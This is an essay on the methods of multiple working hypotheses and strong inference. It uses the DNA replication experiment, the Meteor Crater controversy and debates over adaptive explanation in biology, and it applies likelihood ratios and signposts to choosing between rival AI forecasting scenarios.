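# Multiple working hypotheses and strong inference as a discipline for rival AI scenarios

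## Chamberlin's and Platt's methods, and how evidence separates hypotheses

In the method of multiple working hypotheses, which comes from geology, an investigator develops every tenable explanation of a phenomenon side by side so that none becomes a favorite. Strong inference is a later and stricter procedure from the laboratory sciences of the mid-twentieth century. The investigator lists alternative hypotheses, runs a test that excludes some of them, and repeats the cycle on those that remain. Both methods are remedies for the habit of thinking of one explanation, growing fond of it, and collecting facts that agree with it.

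It is easy to fall into that habit when forecasting artificial intelligence. Nobody can yet check a claim about what AI will have done to the economy in ten years, and forecasters often present such claims as a scenario, a dated, step-by-step account of how events could unfold. Writing a detailed scenario takes a lot of work, and the author may well become attached to it. The older methods can help only if authors write several scenarios that differ on something people can observe fairly soon.

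### Chamberlin's family of hypotheses

In February 1890, *Science* published *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture by Thomas C. Chamberlin, a glacial geologist who was then president of the University of Wisconsin. Chamberlin divided the history of intellectual method into three phases.

Chamberlin called the first the method of the ruling theory. Someone explains a new phenomenon before examining it properly, then explains similar phenomena the same way for consistency. The explanation soon becomes a general theory based only on that first hasty look. Its author holds it tentatively for a while, but Chamberlin thought this caution was an illusion, because "parental affection" had already set in and the theory was now "lovingly tentative". The author dwells on facts that fit, passes over facts that don't, and unknowingly forces the theory and the facts to fit each other.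 Eventually the author relies on the theory to decide what to look for.

Chamberlin published a shorter version for geologists in 1897. The *Journal of Geology* reprinted it a century later, with an introduction by David Raup, as Raup and Chamberlin (1995), *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*. The shorter version adds an example of how a ruling theory seems to gain support. Ancient philosophers explained rising bodies by a principle of levity. Each rising body they applied it to looked like another fact in its favor, but even a thousand such applications added no evidence.

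Reformers had tried to prevent attachment to ruling theories by forbidding theory and collecting only facts. Chamberlin thought this was a mistake because research becomes lifeless when nobody asks about causes. The second phase, the working hypothesis, was better because the investigator uses a hypothesis to decide which facts to look for and cares more about the facts than the hypothesis. But a single working hypothesis very easily becomes a ruling theory, since people grow as fond of an idea they call a hypothesis as of one they call a theory.

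So in the third phase, the investigator tries to bring into view every rational explanation and to develop each tenable one, including those that other people proposed, and becomes "the parent of a family of hypotheses". Chamberlin argued that this keeps the investigator from becoming too attached to any one of them. He saw two other benefits. Each hypothesis points to its own kind of evidence, so an investigator with a full set looks in places that a single one would not suggest. And evidence gathered for one hypothesis may end up supporting another, as when the naturalist Louis Agassiz described "prophetic" characters in animals and the evolutionists found his descriptions useful for their own theory.

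Chamberlin's most frequent example was the origin of the Great Lakes basins. Geologists had proposed three causes, each supported by good evidence. Glacial debris had blocked the outlets of river valleys that existed before the ice came. Lobes of ice had filled these valleys and dug them deeper, and the debris on the far side of the basins contained much material from their floors. The crust beneath had also bent downward, which Chamberlin attributed in the 1897 text to the weight of the ice. He accepted all three causes and doubted that even together they were enough. Geologists still had to work out how much each had contributed, and he thought someone who had set out to prove a single cause, such as glacial digging, was unlikely to manage that.

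Chamberlin meant his method to keep investigators from growing attached to one hypothesis, but he did not compare investigators who used it with those who did not. He appealed to what his fellow naturalists would recognize from their own experience. Raup writes in his introduction that some geologists think nobody could be so impartial, and that the Princeton petrologist A. F. Buddington used to say "No progress without prejudice!" Chamberlin conceded in 1897 that a plan of field or laboratory work must often follow one hypothesis ahead of the others. He treated this as a detail of execution, but it seems more serious, because the hypothesis investigated first also has the first chance to gain supporters.

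### Forecasts and vacillation

In his 1890 lecture, Chamberlin thought the method also belonged in practical affairs, above all in the inquiries people make before starting an enterprise. He left this out of the 1897 version, which he narrowed to geology.

People begin most enterprises without knowing all the factors that will enter into them. Chamberlin wrote that someone with one preconceived theory of what will happen is almost certain to misread the facts, while someone who carries "hypothetical forecasts of the various contingencies that may arise" is more likely to recognize the one that does arise and has already thought about how to act on it. He compared this second person to a helmsman who keeps the helm in hand instead of nailing it down. He applied the same idea to judging other people's motives, and made a point that matters for forecasting, which is that the more fully observers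 have worked out what evidence would distinguish one motive from another, the more easily they see that the evidence they have is insufficient.

He also warned that people who work with several hypotheses may change course too readily. Their minds sway toward one hypothesis or another as the evidence shifts, and in general they should. But in the middle of an enterprise nobody can weigh evidence exactly, and each new difficulty tempts the planner to abandon a course that was right. A worse policy that people stick to may bring better results than "a vacillation between better policies". A quick decision with a small error is sometimes better than an exact one that comes late, and Chamberlin compared the over-sensitive mind to a chemist's balance, which is too delicate for weighing coarse goods.

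Bruce Railsback (2004), in *T. C. Chamberlin's "Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses"*, a summary for geology students, took the opposite view, arguing that vacillation may be bad for the researcher but is preferable to a rush to a false conclusion. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Railsback had in mind someone studying a rock, who can take more time, while Chamberlin was thinking of someone steering a ship. AI forecasts serve both researchers who can wait and officials or managers who have to choose a policy now, so advice that suits one group may harm the other.

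Chamberlin noted another drawback: people who use the method tend to speak and write less, because they can think along several lines at once but can put only one into words at a time. Railsback's remedy is to keep a written list of the hypotheses. The problem is worse for scenarios, because a story follows a single line of events.

### Platt's cycle of exclusions

Seventy-four years after the lecture, John R. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, asked why some sciences move so much faster than others. He had molecular biology and high-energy physics in mind as the fast ones. The usual answers were that these subjects were easier, or attracted better people or more money. Platt thought the main cause was a habit of reasoning, which he set out as a cycle:

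1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment, whose possible outcomes will each exclude one or more of the hypotheses as nearly as possible.
3. Carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result.
4. Go back to the start with finer hypotheses about whatever remains.

Platt numbered the last step 1′ because it repeats the first. He compared the procedure to climbing a tree, where the result at each fork decides which branch to take. One of his examples was how nineteenth-century chemists tested whether the bonds in the benzene ring alternate between two kinds or are all equivalent. Alternating bonds would allow five different compounds in which two of the ring's hydrogen atoms have been replaced, while equivalent bonds would allow only three. Chemists found three. The predictions were different whole numbers, so the chemists could decide between the hypotheses without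 precise measurement.

For everyday use, Platt recommended a test he called "The Question", which is to ask what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis, or what hypothesis a given experiment disproves. He told a story, perhaps apocryphal, about a theoretical chemist who explains to a class why a certain bond is longer in one compound than in another. When a student points out that the table lists it as shorter, the professor says that this is easy to understand too and gives another reason. A theory that can explain either result does not predict which one will occur.

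Platt took the idea of multiple hypotheses from Chamberlin, quoting the 1897 version of his paper, which lacks the pages on practical affairs. He valued the method for its effect on quarrels between scientists. Disproof is hard to bear when each scientist has one hypothesis, because somebody must lose, but having several makes the conflict one between ideas, so people can look for disproofs without embarrassment.

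Platt's evidence was a set of famous successes, including Pasteur's work on microbes and Roentgen's on X-rays. He admitted that anyone can find selected crucial experiments in every field. He never compared fast and slow fields in a way that would separate the method's effect from how tractable the subject was, so his claim about speed has little support. Later critics also disputed his history. The paper's influence is easier to establish. The biologist Douglas Fudge, who gives it to every new member of his laboratory, counted 1,320 citations of it in 2014. Even so, *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* reports that, of 100 randomly selected studies in those two fields, 21 tested two hypotheses and only eight tested more than two.

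### Three ways to copy DNA

Platt's clearest example of the cycle concerns how cells copy DNA. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two strands wound around each other, and suggested that a cell copies it by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. Biologists call this semiconservative copying because each new molecule keeps one old strand. Max Delbrück doubted that the strands could untangle fast enough. He proposed a dispersive scheme, in which the molecule breaks and rejoins as it is copied, leaving old and new pieces mixed along each strand. Gunther Stent proposed a conservative scheme, in which the whole double helix serves as a template for an entirely new one and remains unchanged.

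Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, found a way to track the old material. They grew bacteria for 14 generations on food whose nitrogen was almost all the heavy isotope nitrogen-15, which made the bacteria's DNA heavy. Then they added a large excess of ordinary nitrogen-14, so that new DNA would be light, and took samples as the cells kept dividing. They burst the cells in each sample and spun the contents for 20 hours in a cesium chloride solution. Spinning makes the solution denser toward the outside, and DNA gathers in a band where the solution matches its own density. Heavy and light DNA differed by only 0.014 grams per cubic centimeter, which was enough to produce two separate bands.

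The three schemes predict different bands. In the table, "half-heavy" means DNA that lies midway between heavy and light.

| Scheme | After one generation | After two generations | Result that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light | A single half-heavy band after one generation |
| Semiconservative | All half-heavy | Half half-heavy, half light | None |
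| Dispersive | All half-heavy | All quarter-heavy, in a single band | Separate half-heavy and light bands after two generations |
| *Observed* | *All half-heavy* | *Equal amounts of half-heavy and light* | |

The first generation gave evidence against conservative copying, but it took the second to distinguish between the other two schemes. In a further test, Meselson and Stahl heated half-heavy DNA to 100 °C for half an hour. It separated into equal amounts of heavy and light pieces, each with about half the original molecular weight. Delbrück's scheme mixes old and new material within each strand, so it gives no reason to expect this result, and they considered it ruled out.

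Meselson and Stahl wrote that their experiment had not shown the two conserved "subunits" to be single strands of DNA. In *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* (2009), the philosopher Marcel Weber explained why this caution was warranted. Deriving a prediction from a hypothesis requires auxiliary assumptions, and when the prediction fails, one of those may be false instead of the hypothesis. Here the assumption was that each band contained single double helices. If an old heavy helix and a new light one had instead stuck together end to end, the pair would also have floated at the midpoint, and the result would not have ruled out conservative copying. About five years later, Meselson's student Ron Rolfe addressed this possibility by breaking the DNA into smaller fragments with sound waves and finding that its density did not change. Weber adds that Meselson and Stahl were wrong about another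 assumption, the length of their molecules, which their needles had probably sheared into pieces, and that they were lucky length made no difference to the result.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had earlier made the general argument that no experiment can prove one hypothesis by eliminating the others. He reasoned that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with its auxiliary assumptions, and that a physicist can never be sure the list of hypotheses is complete. Because any list may be incomplete, it needs a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed alternatives is right. Railsback tells students to include it as "none of the above".

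Weber accepts that Duhem was right about deduction but thinks the experiment was still strong evidence, because semiconservative copying explained the bands without further assumptions, while conservative copying had to assume, without explanation, that helices stuck together. *Crucial Experiments* (2026) similarly argues that an experiment can be crucial, in the sense of favoring one rival over others, without being decisive. Both positions give up Platt's apparent promise that a failed prediction would rule out a hypothesis, so they need a way to express how strongly the failure counts against it.

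### Likelihood ratios

Probability theory supplies one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Bayes' rule, in what mathematicians call its odds form, tells an investigator how to use it:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for hypotheses A and B and an observation E:

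P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The vertical bar means "given". If A and B start at odds of 1 to 1, and the observation is four times as probable under A as under B, the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of A. An exclusion in Platt's sense is the extreme case, where the observation has zero probability under one hypothesis.

The DNA experiment shows how this works over several steps. The probabilities here are invented. A hypothetical biologist in 1957 thinks the three schemes equally probable and leaves out the catch-all for simplicity. She gives a half-heavy band after one generation a probability of 0.9 under each of the two schemes that predict it, allowing for experimental error. Under conservative copying she gives it 0.03, only because helices might stick end to end.

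| Scheme | Before | Probability of first result | After first result | Probability of second result | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconservative | 33% | 0.9 | 49% | 0.9 | 94% |
| Dispersive | 33% | 0.9 | 49% | 0.03 | 3% |
| Conservative | 33% | 0.03 | 2% | 0.9 | 3% |

The first result favors semiconservative over conservative copying by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.03, or 30. The ratio between semiconservative and dispersive copying is 1, so the result doesn't change the odds between those two schemes, even though the experiment was elegant and the band was sharp.

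In a similar case from physics that Platt mentions, Niels Bohr's theory of the atom and Erwin Schrödinger's later one predict exactly the same value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light from hydrogen. A measurement that agrees with this value to five decimal places is strong evidence against many other theories, but it cannot help anyone choose between Bohr's and Schrödinger's. The weight of evidence depends on which hypotheses are being compared. For the same reason, the thousand rising bodies in Chamberlin's example were worthless as evidence if every rival account also predicted that they would rise.

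In the last row of the table, the second result adds no independent evidence against conservative copying. If each helix sticks to the copy it has just produced, two generations give equal amounts of half-heavy and light DNA, which is what Meselson and Stahl saw. A mistaken assumption that the helices separate would explain both results, so anyone who already doubts that assumption learns nothing more from the second. Rolfe's sound waves were more informative at that point than any number of further generations because they tested that assumption. They still could not bring the probability of conservative copying to zero. Weber points out that a stubborn defender could have proposed chemical links between the helices strong enough to survive the treatment.

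Counting evidence in bits is often convenient because bits add up. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 is zero bits, 2 is one bit, 4 is two bits and 30 is about 4.9 bits. Five observations of one bit each, all favoring the same hypothesis, turn even odds into 32 to 1. This holds only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis, and the trap in the table occurs when they are not.

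The catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", is hard to fit into this scheme. An investigator can give it a starting probability, say 10 percent, but then has to estimate how probable each observation would be if some unknown hypothesis were true, and there is no good way to do that. Writing down a rough figure is still better than leaving the catch-all out, because leaving it out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no observation can raise.

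### Combination or exclusion

Platt presented his method as a completion of Chamberlin's, but the two differ on how many hypotheses should remain at the end. Chamberlin expected several to survive, because most of the phenomena he studied had several causes, and he wrote in the 1897 text that "Honors must often be divided between hypotheses." Platt wanted to exclude hypotheses, and held that any conclusion that is not an exclusion is insecure. Fudge, explaining how he teaches strong inference, states its condition: the detective work begins if one assumes that one hypothesis is correct and the others are wrong.

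The Great Lakes do not meet that condition. Rock from the lake floors in the glacial debris shows that ice did some of the digging, but it doesn't rule out a role for river valleys or the bending of the crust. Platt describes a similar argument among biologists at a 1958 conference in Boulder. The physicist Leo Szilard said that there were only about five ways a cell could make proteins, and that a few experiments would distinguish them. A distinguished cell biologist replied that no two cells have the same properties. Platt thought the successes of molecular biology had proved Szilard right. They did for the copying of DNA, which turned out to have one mechanism. Chamberlin's lake basins were a different sort of problem because several causes could have contributed to them, and a preference for clean exclusions would not have changed that.

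The two methods can be combined by restating the hypotheses as claims about amounts. "Ice dug the basins" and "rivers cut the basins" can both be true, but ice cannot account for both more than half and less than half of the depth. A geologist can therefore look for a measurement that is more probable under one of those claims than under the other. This fits Chamberlin's view that the task was to determine how much each cause contributed. It fits Platt's view less well, since he distrusted numbers and thought that most great questions in science were qualitative.

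Writers of AI scenarios face the same choice. AI systems that do AI research might speed up progress while a shortage of computer chips slows it down. Like ice and rivers, these two causes could act at once, so writing one scenario for each does not produce alternatives. Strictly rival scenarios rest on conflicting views of how the world works, and at most one of them can be right. One might hold that automated research accelerates progress despite the shortage, and the other that the shortage cancels the gain and progress stays at its present pace.

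Forecasters need signposts to tell rival scenarios apart before the final outcome. A signpost is an observable event or measurement, due before that outcome, to which rival scenarios assign different probabilities. If two scenarios assign the same probability to AI companies earning much more money next year, a year of record revenue provides zero bits of evidence between them. A better signpost would be whether research teams using AI finish a certain kind of project in half the usual time by a set date, if the first scenario gives this a 60 percent chance and the second gives it 30 percent. If the teams succeed, the likelihood ratio is 2, or one bit in favor of the first scenario. If they do not, the ratio is 40 to 70, or about 0.8 of a bit in favor of the second. Either result is only weak evidence, so a forecaster would want several such signposts that do not all depend on one assumption.

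Small ratios also weaken Chamberlin's warning somewhat. The odds may move with every signpost, but the plan doesn't have to. A planner can decide in advance to change it at odds of, say, 8 to 1, and ignore the daily swings below that. The probabilities also have to be written down in advance, because otherwise they can be adjusted to fit the result. Once the student had read out the table, Platt's chemistry professor could have given either bond length a probability of 90 percent.

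## A crater that the method got wrong

In 1891 the American geologist Grove Karl Gilbert studied Coon Butte in northern Arizona, now better known as Meteor Crater. He worked out what two rival hypotheses about its origin predicted, took careful measurements to decide between them, and ended up favoring the wrong one.

Gilbert knew the method well. He had recommended entertaining several hypotheses at once in an address ten years before he presented this case, and he praised Chamberlin's account of the method. In *The Origin of Hypotheses, Illustrated by the Discussion of a Topographic Problem*, Gilbert (1896) used the crater to teach other scientists how investigators invent hypotheses and tests. He wrote that the investigator should act as a judge among the rivals and look for features that "cannot consist with all the hypotheses".

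### Two hypotheses and two tests

The crater is about three-quarters of a mile wide. Its floor is 400 feet below the surrounding plain, and its rim rises 150 to 200 feet above the plain. The rim consists of limestone and sandstone, with no volcanic rock, although the nearest volcanic crater is only ten miles away. Collectors had found more than a thousand pieces of metallic iron nearby. Shepherds who camped there in 1886 thought an explosion had thrown out the rock and the iron together. In 1891 the mineralogist A. E. Foote identified the iron as meteoric, which meant it had not come out of the ground, but he did not try to explain the crater.

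Gilbert heard Foote's paper and suggested that one meteorite, much larger than the rest, had made the crater. He had already been wondering what would happen if a small "star" hit the earth, thinking of the craters that raindrops leave in mud and steel shot leaves in armor plate. His colleague Willard Johnson visited the site first and concluded instead that volcanic heat had turned underground water into steam, which had blown the rock out. In that case, the iron would have landed at the same spot by chance.

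Gilbert put the odds against such a coincidence at 800 to 1 or more. He warned that this did not make an impact 800 times as probable as a steam explosion, but he set out expecting to find a buried meteorite. William Morris Davis's memoir *Grove Karl Gilbert* quotes a letter in which Gilbert told a friend he was going to "hunt a star".

Drilling would have cost too much, so Gilbert devised two indirect tests. The first compared volumes. If steam had emptied the hole, the rock in the rim would exactly refill it. If a buried meteorite took up some of the space, the rim would hold more rock than the hole could fit. He estimated the meteorite's size by firing clay balls at a clay target. A crater this wide probably needed a body 1,500 feet in diameter, though one of 750 feet might have been just enough. The second test was magnetic, because that much iron should disturb a compass. Marcus Baker,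 an expert magnetic observer, took readings along two lines across the crater, one of which continued for three and a half miles over the plain.

| Test | If a meteorite lies below | If steam made the hole | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of rim minus volume of hole | About 7.5 to 60 million cubic yards | Zero | Zero (82 million cubic yards each) |
| Direction and strength of magnetism | Varies near the crater | Uniform | Uniform, within the error of the instruments |

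Gilbert then checked the instruments against a pile of iron cannon at the Washington Navy Yard. He concluded that they would have failed to detect an iron ball 1,500 feet across only if it lay at least 50 miles down, and a 500-foot ball only if it lay at least 10 miles down.

### The verdict for steam

Gilbert now treated steam as "the only surviving theory" and tested it too. A rough calculation suggested that heated water in the sandstone could have supplied about enough energy. In 1888 steam had blown open a Japanese volcano and left a crater 19 times as large. He also cited Lonar Lake in India, a round hollow in volcanic rock that the geologist W. T. Blanford thought only a volcanic explosion could have made. Geologists now regard Lonar as an impact crater, so it should have counted as evidence for an impact.

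According to Davis, Gilbert clearly preferred steam early in 1892 but left the question open in the address he published four years later. The address ends with objections from Edwin Howell, who had handled much of the iron. Howell noticed that each piece was complete and did not look broken off another. He inferred that the pieces had once sat inside a large mass of stone or iron sulfide, like plums in a pudding. Such a body could be very large and still barely move a compass needle. He added that the impact might have compressed the rock underneath, which would make the comparison of volumes unreliable. Gilbert granted that these points reopened the question.

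Other geologists paid more attention to Gilbert's conclusion than to his doubts. Rosen (2015), in *Mineral discovery ends Meteor Crater debate*, reports that they accepted the steam explosion hypothesis and refused to give it up as evidence against it accumulated. Some at the U.S. Geological Survey, Gilbert's institution, still defended it after he died in 1918.

### What happened to the meteorite

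Much of that evidence came from Daniel Barringer, a lawyer turned geologist who acquired the mining rights in 1903 without having seen the place. He was sure that a meteorite had made the crater and that he could dig the meteorite up and sell its iron. In 1905 he reported that the layers of rock in the debris lay in reverse order, that some of the sandstone had become a powder too fine to feel gritty between the teeth, and that meteorites were mixed in with the debris.

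The mixing of iron with the debris was a better test than either of Gilbert's. Gilbert had supposed that the iron fell after the steam explosion, in which case it should lie on top of the debris. Iron that arrived with the impact could be anywhere in it. Digging could check this without assuming anything about what lay under the crater floor, whereas both of Gilbert's tests depended on a large meteorite still being there.

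Barringer made the same assumption, and it cost him and his backers more than $600,000. After two decades of drilling, he consulted the astronomer Forest Moulton, who had worked with Chamberlin on the origin of the planets. Rosen writes that Moulton estimated the meteorite at under 500,000 tons, compared with the 10 million Barringer had hoped for, and calculated that most of it had vaporized on impact. Barringer died of a heart attack in 1929, a week after Moulton's final message.

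Later estimates vary, but all are far below Gilbert's. *Impact mechanics at Meteor Crater, Arizona* (Shoemaker, 1959) inferred a speed of about 15 kilometers per second and an energy of 1.4 to 1.7 megatons of TNT, which corresponds to an iron ball about 81 feet across and weighing 63,000 tons. The Planetary Science Institute's *Barringer Impact Crater* gives a diameter of 40 meters, or about 130 feet, and a weight of 300,000 tons. Even if Shoemaker's ball had stayed whole, it would have filled only about 10,000 cubic yards, or one part in 8,000 of the hole. Gilbert could not have measured so small a difference.

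The magnetic survey was more sensitive. Based on the cannon calibration, it should have detected an intact iron ball of that size from more than a mile away, so it correctly ruled out such a ball. The metal had scattered, and Shoemaker found it under the floor as fine particles in glass. He also cited an estimate of 12,000 tons of fine meteoritic debris around the crater, whereas Gilbert had estimated that all the iron found weighed ten tons.

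Unlike Gilbert, Shoemaker could compare the crater with one made by a nuclear explosion. In 1955 the United States had set off a 1.2-kiloton device 67 feet underground in Nevada. The explosion peeled back the rock layers at the rim and dropped debris with the layers in reverse order, just as in Arizona. Some of the Arizona sandstone had also melted, although the quartz in it melts well above the usual temperature of magma. Drillers had reached ordinary rock beneath the shattered zone, and none of that deeper rock appeared in the debris, which is hard to reconcile with an explosion driven by lava from below.

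*First natural occurrence of coesite* (Chao, Shoemaker and Madsen, 1960) then reported abundant coesite in the crater's sandstone. Coesite is a dense form of quartz that a chemist had first made in 1953, under pressures far higher than steam could build up beneath a few hundred feet of rock. For practical purposes, the discovery ruled out a steam explosion, which is the kind of exclusion Platt wanted, but Gilbert could not have looked for coesite because nobody knew of it in his time.

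### Duhem's problem

Gilbert went wrong by making the auxiliary assumption that the meteorite was large and still in one piece. He could not determine from his null results whether to reject this assumption or the impact hypothesis, which is an example of Duhem's problem.

Duhem's answer was that logic cannot determine which assumption is wrong and that a physicist has to use good sense. Likelihood ratios make this more definite. Suppose, with invented figures, that Gilbert started at 100 to 1 against an impact, since he knew of many volcanic craters and no impact crater on earth. His 800-to-1 coincidence is then a likelihood ratio in favor of impact. Suppose also that each test had an independent 5 percent chance of missing a large buried meteorite and no chance of detecting one that wasn't there.

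| Odds of impact against steam | Sure that a large meteorite would remain | 90 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| Given iron at the crater | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| After both tests find nothing | 1 to 50 | About 4 to 5 |

If Gilbert had allowed a 10 percent chance that no large meteorite would remain, he would have ended close to even odds, roughly the uncertainty Davis found in the address. The two null results together could then shift the odds by a factor of only about ten, because both depended on the same assumption, as the two generations of bacteria did.

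Anyone can misuse this reply to Duhem to protect a favorite hypothesis by blaming an assumption. Barringer could blame each dry hole on drilling in the wrong place. Moulton's revision was better justified, because he derived it from the energy of the impact and people could test it by looking for the remains of a projectile that had vaporized or melted. Researchers have since found such remains. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Characterizing Meteor Crater Impact Melts Through Geochemistry and Textural Analysis* describes centimeter-sized lumps of melted rock mixed with melted projectile.

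### Hypotheses missing from the list

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raises a different objection, the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory after rejecting its known rivals, even though the evidence supported another theory that nobody had thought of yet just as well. Stanford concludes that elimination is unreliable when we have no good reason to think the list of theories is complete.

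Coon Butte fits this description too. Gilbert listed impact and explosion as rivals, and he mentioned Warren Upham's proposal combining them, in which a meteorite set off steam that was already about to explode. His list did not include the possibility that a fast enough meteorite would explode by itself. Gilbert argued in the same address that hypotheses always come from analogy, which may explain the gap, since steel shot and pebbles in mud don't vaporize. The earliest paper Shoemaker cites that likened impacts to explosions dates from 1924.

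The usual reply is that comparing the listed hypotheses is still worthwhile, as long as the surviving hypothesis is credited only with doing better than the others on the list and the catch-all keeps some probability. That is right, but it gives up much of what Platt promised. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to get near the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis. McDonald argues that neither strategy is better in general. Which one works better depends on how the truth relates to the explanations that come most easily to mind, and nobody can know that in advance.

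The paleontologist J. G. Johnson doubted in 1990 that individuals use Chamberlin's method at all. He thought testing every possible answer would waste enormous effort, and that a diverse community perhaps achieves the same goal over time. The history of the crater gives his view some support. Barringer clearly had a ruling theory, yet he collected evidence that the more impartial Gilbert had missed. But the community still took more than half a century to reach the right answer, and Barringer's persistence in seeking the buried iron ruined his business.

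### Platt's selective history

In *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001) raise both of these objections and point out that the comparison between fast and slow sciences is missing. From a closer reading of the history, they argue that some of Platt's model cases did not use strong inference and that he left out important advances made by other methods. They also complain that he was vague about how to carry out each step.

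The biologist Rowland Davis defended the article in 2006, mainly by claiming less for it. He conceded flaws in its history and philosophy, but thought that critics and admirers alike had taken it too seriously. He saw it as an inspirational tract that had never set out a formal method. Fudge, who recalls that the article had a profound effect on his development as a scientist, is a good example of the reader Davis had in mind. This is a fair defense of giving the paper to students, but it provides no reason to expect the method to produce better answers.

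### Forecasts that cannot be rerun

The objections to Platt's history matter least for forecasting. They weaken the case that strong inference will speed up a field, but a signpost can separate two scenarios even if Platt was wrong about molecular biology.

Duhem's problem matters more for AI scenarios than for the crater. The crater was a single event too, and Davis thought uncertainty was characteristic of any study of a single phenomenon, but geologists were able to return to it with better tests for 70 years. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will halve the time research projects take by 2028, and assumes that the supply of chips will keep growing. If the supply stalls and projects take as long as before, she can blame the chip supply, and nobody can test that explanation by running 2028 again with more chips.

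She can limit the damage by forecasting the two cases separately beforehand. Say she gives the speed-up a 60 percent chance if the supply grows and 20 percent if it stalls, while a rival gives it 30 and 10 percent. If the supply grows and no speed-up comes, the likelihood ratio is 70 to 40 in the rival's favor. If the supply stalls and no speed-up comes, the ratio is only 90 to 80, which is almost no evidence.

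Unconceived alternatives are harder to deal with. A forecaster can add a new scenario once events no longer match any of the old ones, but she will write it to fit what has already happened, so only future signposts can test it.

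## Biologists against single adaptive stories

In 1979 two Harvard biologists, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, accused their colleagues of replacing each failed account of how a trait evolved with another of the same kind, written to fit the facts they already had. A careless forecaster repairs a scenario in the same way. The dispute that followed was largely about which explanations belong on the list of hypotheses. Biologists later made more progress by comparing several explanations of one trait, the zebra's stripes, against each other.

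### Gould and Lewontin's complaint

In an adaptive explanation, a trait became common because natural selection favored it for something it did. *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions* (Lloyd, 2015) gives the example of the anteater's tongue. The ancestors of anteaters varied in tongue length, and those with longer tongues had an advantage because they reached more ants. Over many generations the tongues grew to 25 inches. Showing that a trait is useful today does not establish this kind of claim about the past, because the trait may have arisen for another reason and become useful later.

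In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin described how biologists routinely divided an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive explanation for each. These biologists followed the rule "If one adaptive argument fails, try another one," and did not ask whether the trait was an adaptation at all.

Gould and Lewontin wrote that they would have objected less if biologists gave up on adaptation when it failed some explicit test, because the alternatives would then get their chance. They also thought biologists accepted adaptive explanations too easily, often requiring only consistency with natural selection, when "plausible stories can always be told." An explanation that fits the known facts but that nobody has tested against an alternative is called a just-so story, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got its spots and the camel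 its hump.

The neglected alternatives included by-products, chance, constraints on development, and ancestry. Men's nipples are a by-product, because male and female embryos develop from the same plan and only women's nipples feed infants. Chance, which biologists call drift, can make a harmless variant common, especially in a population started by a few founders. Mammal embryos still form gill arches, as their distant ancestors did, because later development depends on them. Insects and crabs have to molt because they inherited an external skeleton from an ancestor. A biologist could invent a benefit for any of these traits.

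The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces left where a dome rests on arches. Putting a dome on arches always creates these spaces, but in St. Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the builders had wanted the spaces for the mosaics.

### Mayr's defense of trying again

Their Harvard colleague Ernst Mayr, one of the founders of modern evolutionary biology, wrote the best-known reply, *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983). He agreed that the attack on unsupported explanations was "fully justified", though he thought few of his contemporaries were guilty. But he saw nothing wrong with replacing a failed hypothesis with another. Researchers studying how birds navigate had investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn, and nobody thought this improper. Asking what an organ is for had also led to discoveries. Asking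 why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood.

Mayr thought biologists must first try to explain a trait by selection, and may tentatively call it a product of chance only "after all attempts to do so have failed". His reason was that they can make selection probable by showing that it would favor the trait, but can probably never prove that the trait arose by chance, since almost any change might have.

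The comparison with birds is weaker than it looks, because a trait need not have a function. A bird that finds its way home must be using some cue, so when one candidate fails, another must be right. Mayr's rule also makes it almost impossible to conclude that chance explains a trait, because an inventive biologist can always think of another adaptive explanation. The rule treats chance as a catch-all without predictions of its own, a view that was already out of date when Mayr published. Lloyd notes that in the same year Martin Kreitman introduced a technique that uses DNA sequences to test statistically between selection and drift.

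Mayr was more helpful on how to test an adaptive explanation. He praised a study of fleas by Robert Traub, who found that unrelated fleas living on the same kinds of host had evolved similar bristles. The bristles matched the host's hair so closely that Traub could glance at a new species of flea and correctly describe some features of its host. Mayr drew from this a general procedure in which the biologist finds a trait that goes with some feature of the environment, then checks whether other organisms exposed to it have evolved the same trait. If they have not, either selection did not produce the trait or there is more than one way to adapt.

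### Questions that leave out answers

Many researchers who study animal and human behavior follow Mayr in assuming at the start that a trait is an adaptation, and promise to drop the assumption if the evidence goes against it. Lloyd, a philosopher of biology, argues that this is riskier than it sounds because they begin by asking "What is the function of this trait?" Every answer to that question has the form "Its function is F" or "Its function is G," so "It is a by-product" doesn't count as an answer.

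Lloyd would instead ask whether the trait has a function or, more generally, what evolutionary factors account for its form and distribution. Possible answers then include by-products, ancestry, drift and combinations of causes. Biologists can still investigate functions first, as Lloyd expects them to.

The question biologists start with affects how they treat evidence. Paul Andrews and colleagues, who defend the adaptationist approach, wrote in 2002 that confidence in a non-adaptive explanation increases only when researchers have considered and rejected plausible adaptive ones. Lloyd replies that this would make sense if there were only two possibilities and each excluded the other. Likelihood ratios support her view, because researchers can use them to compare a by-product explanation with any single rival without first rejecting all the others.

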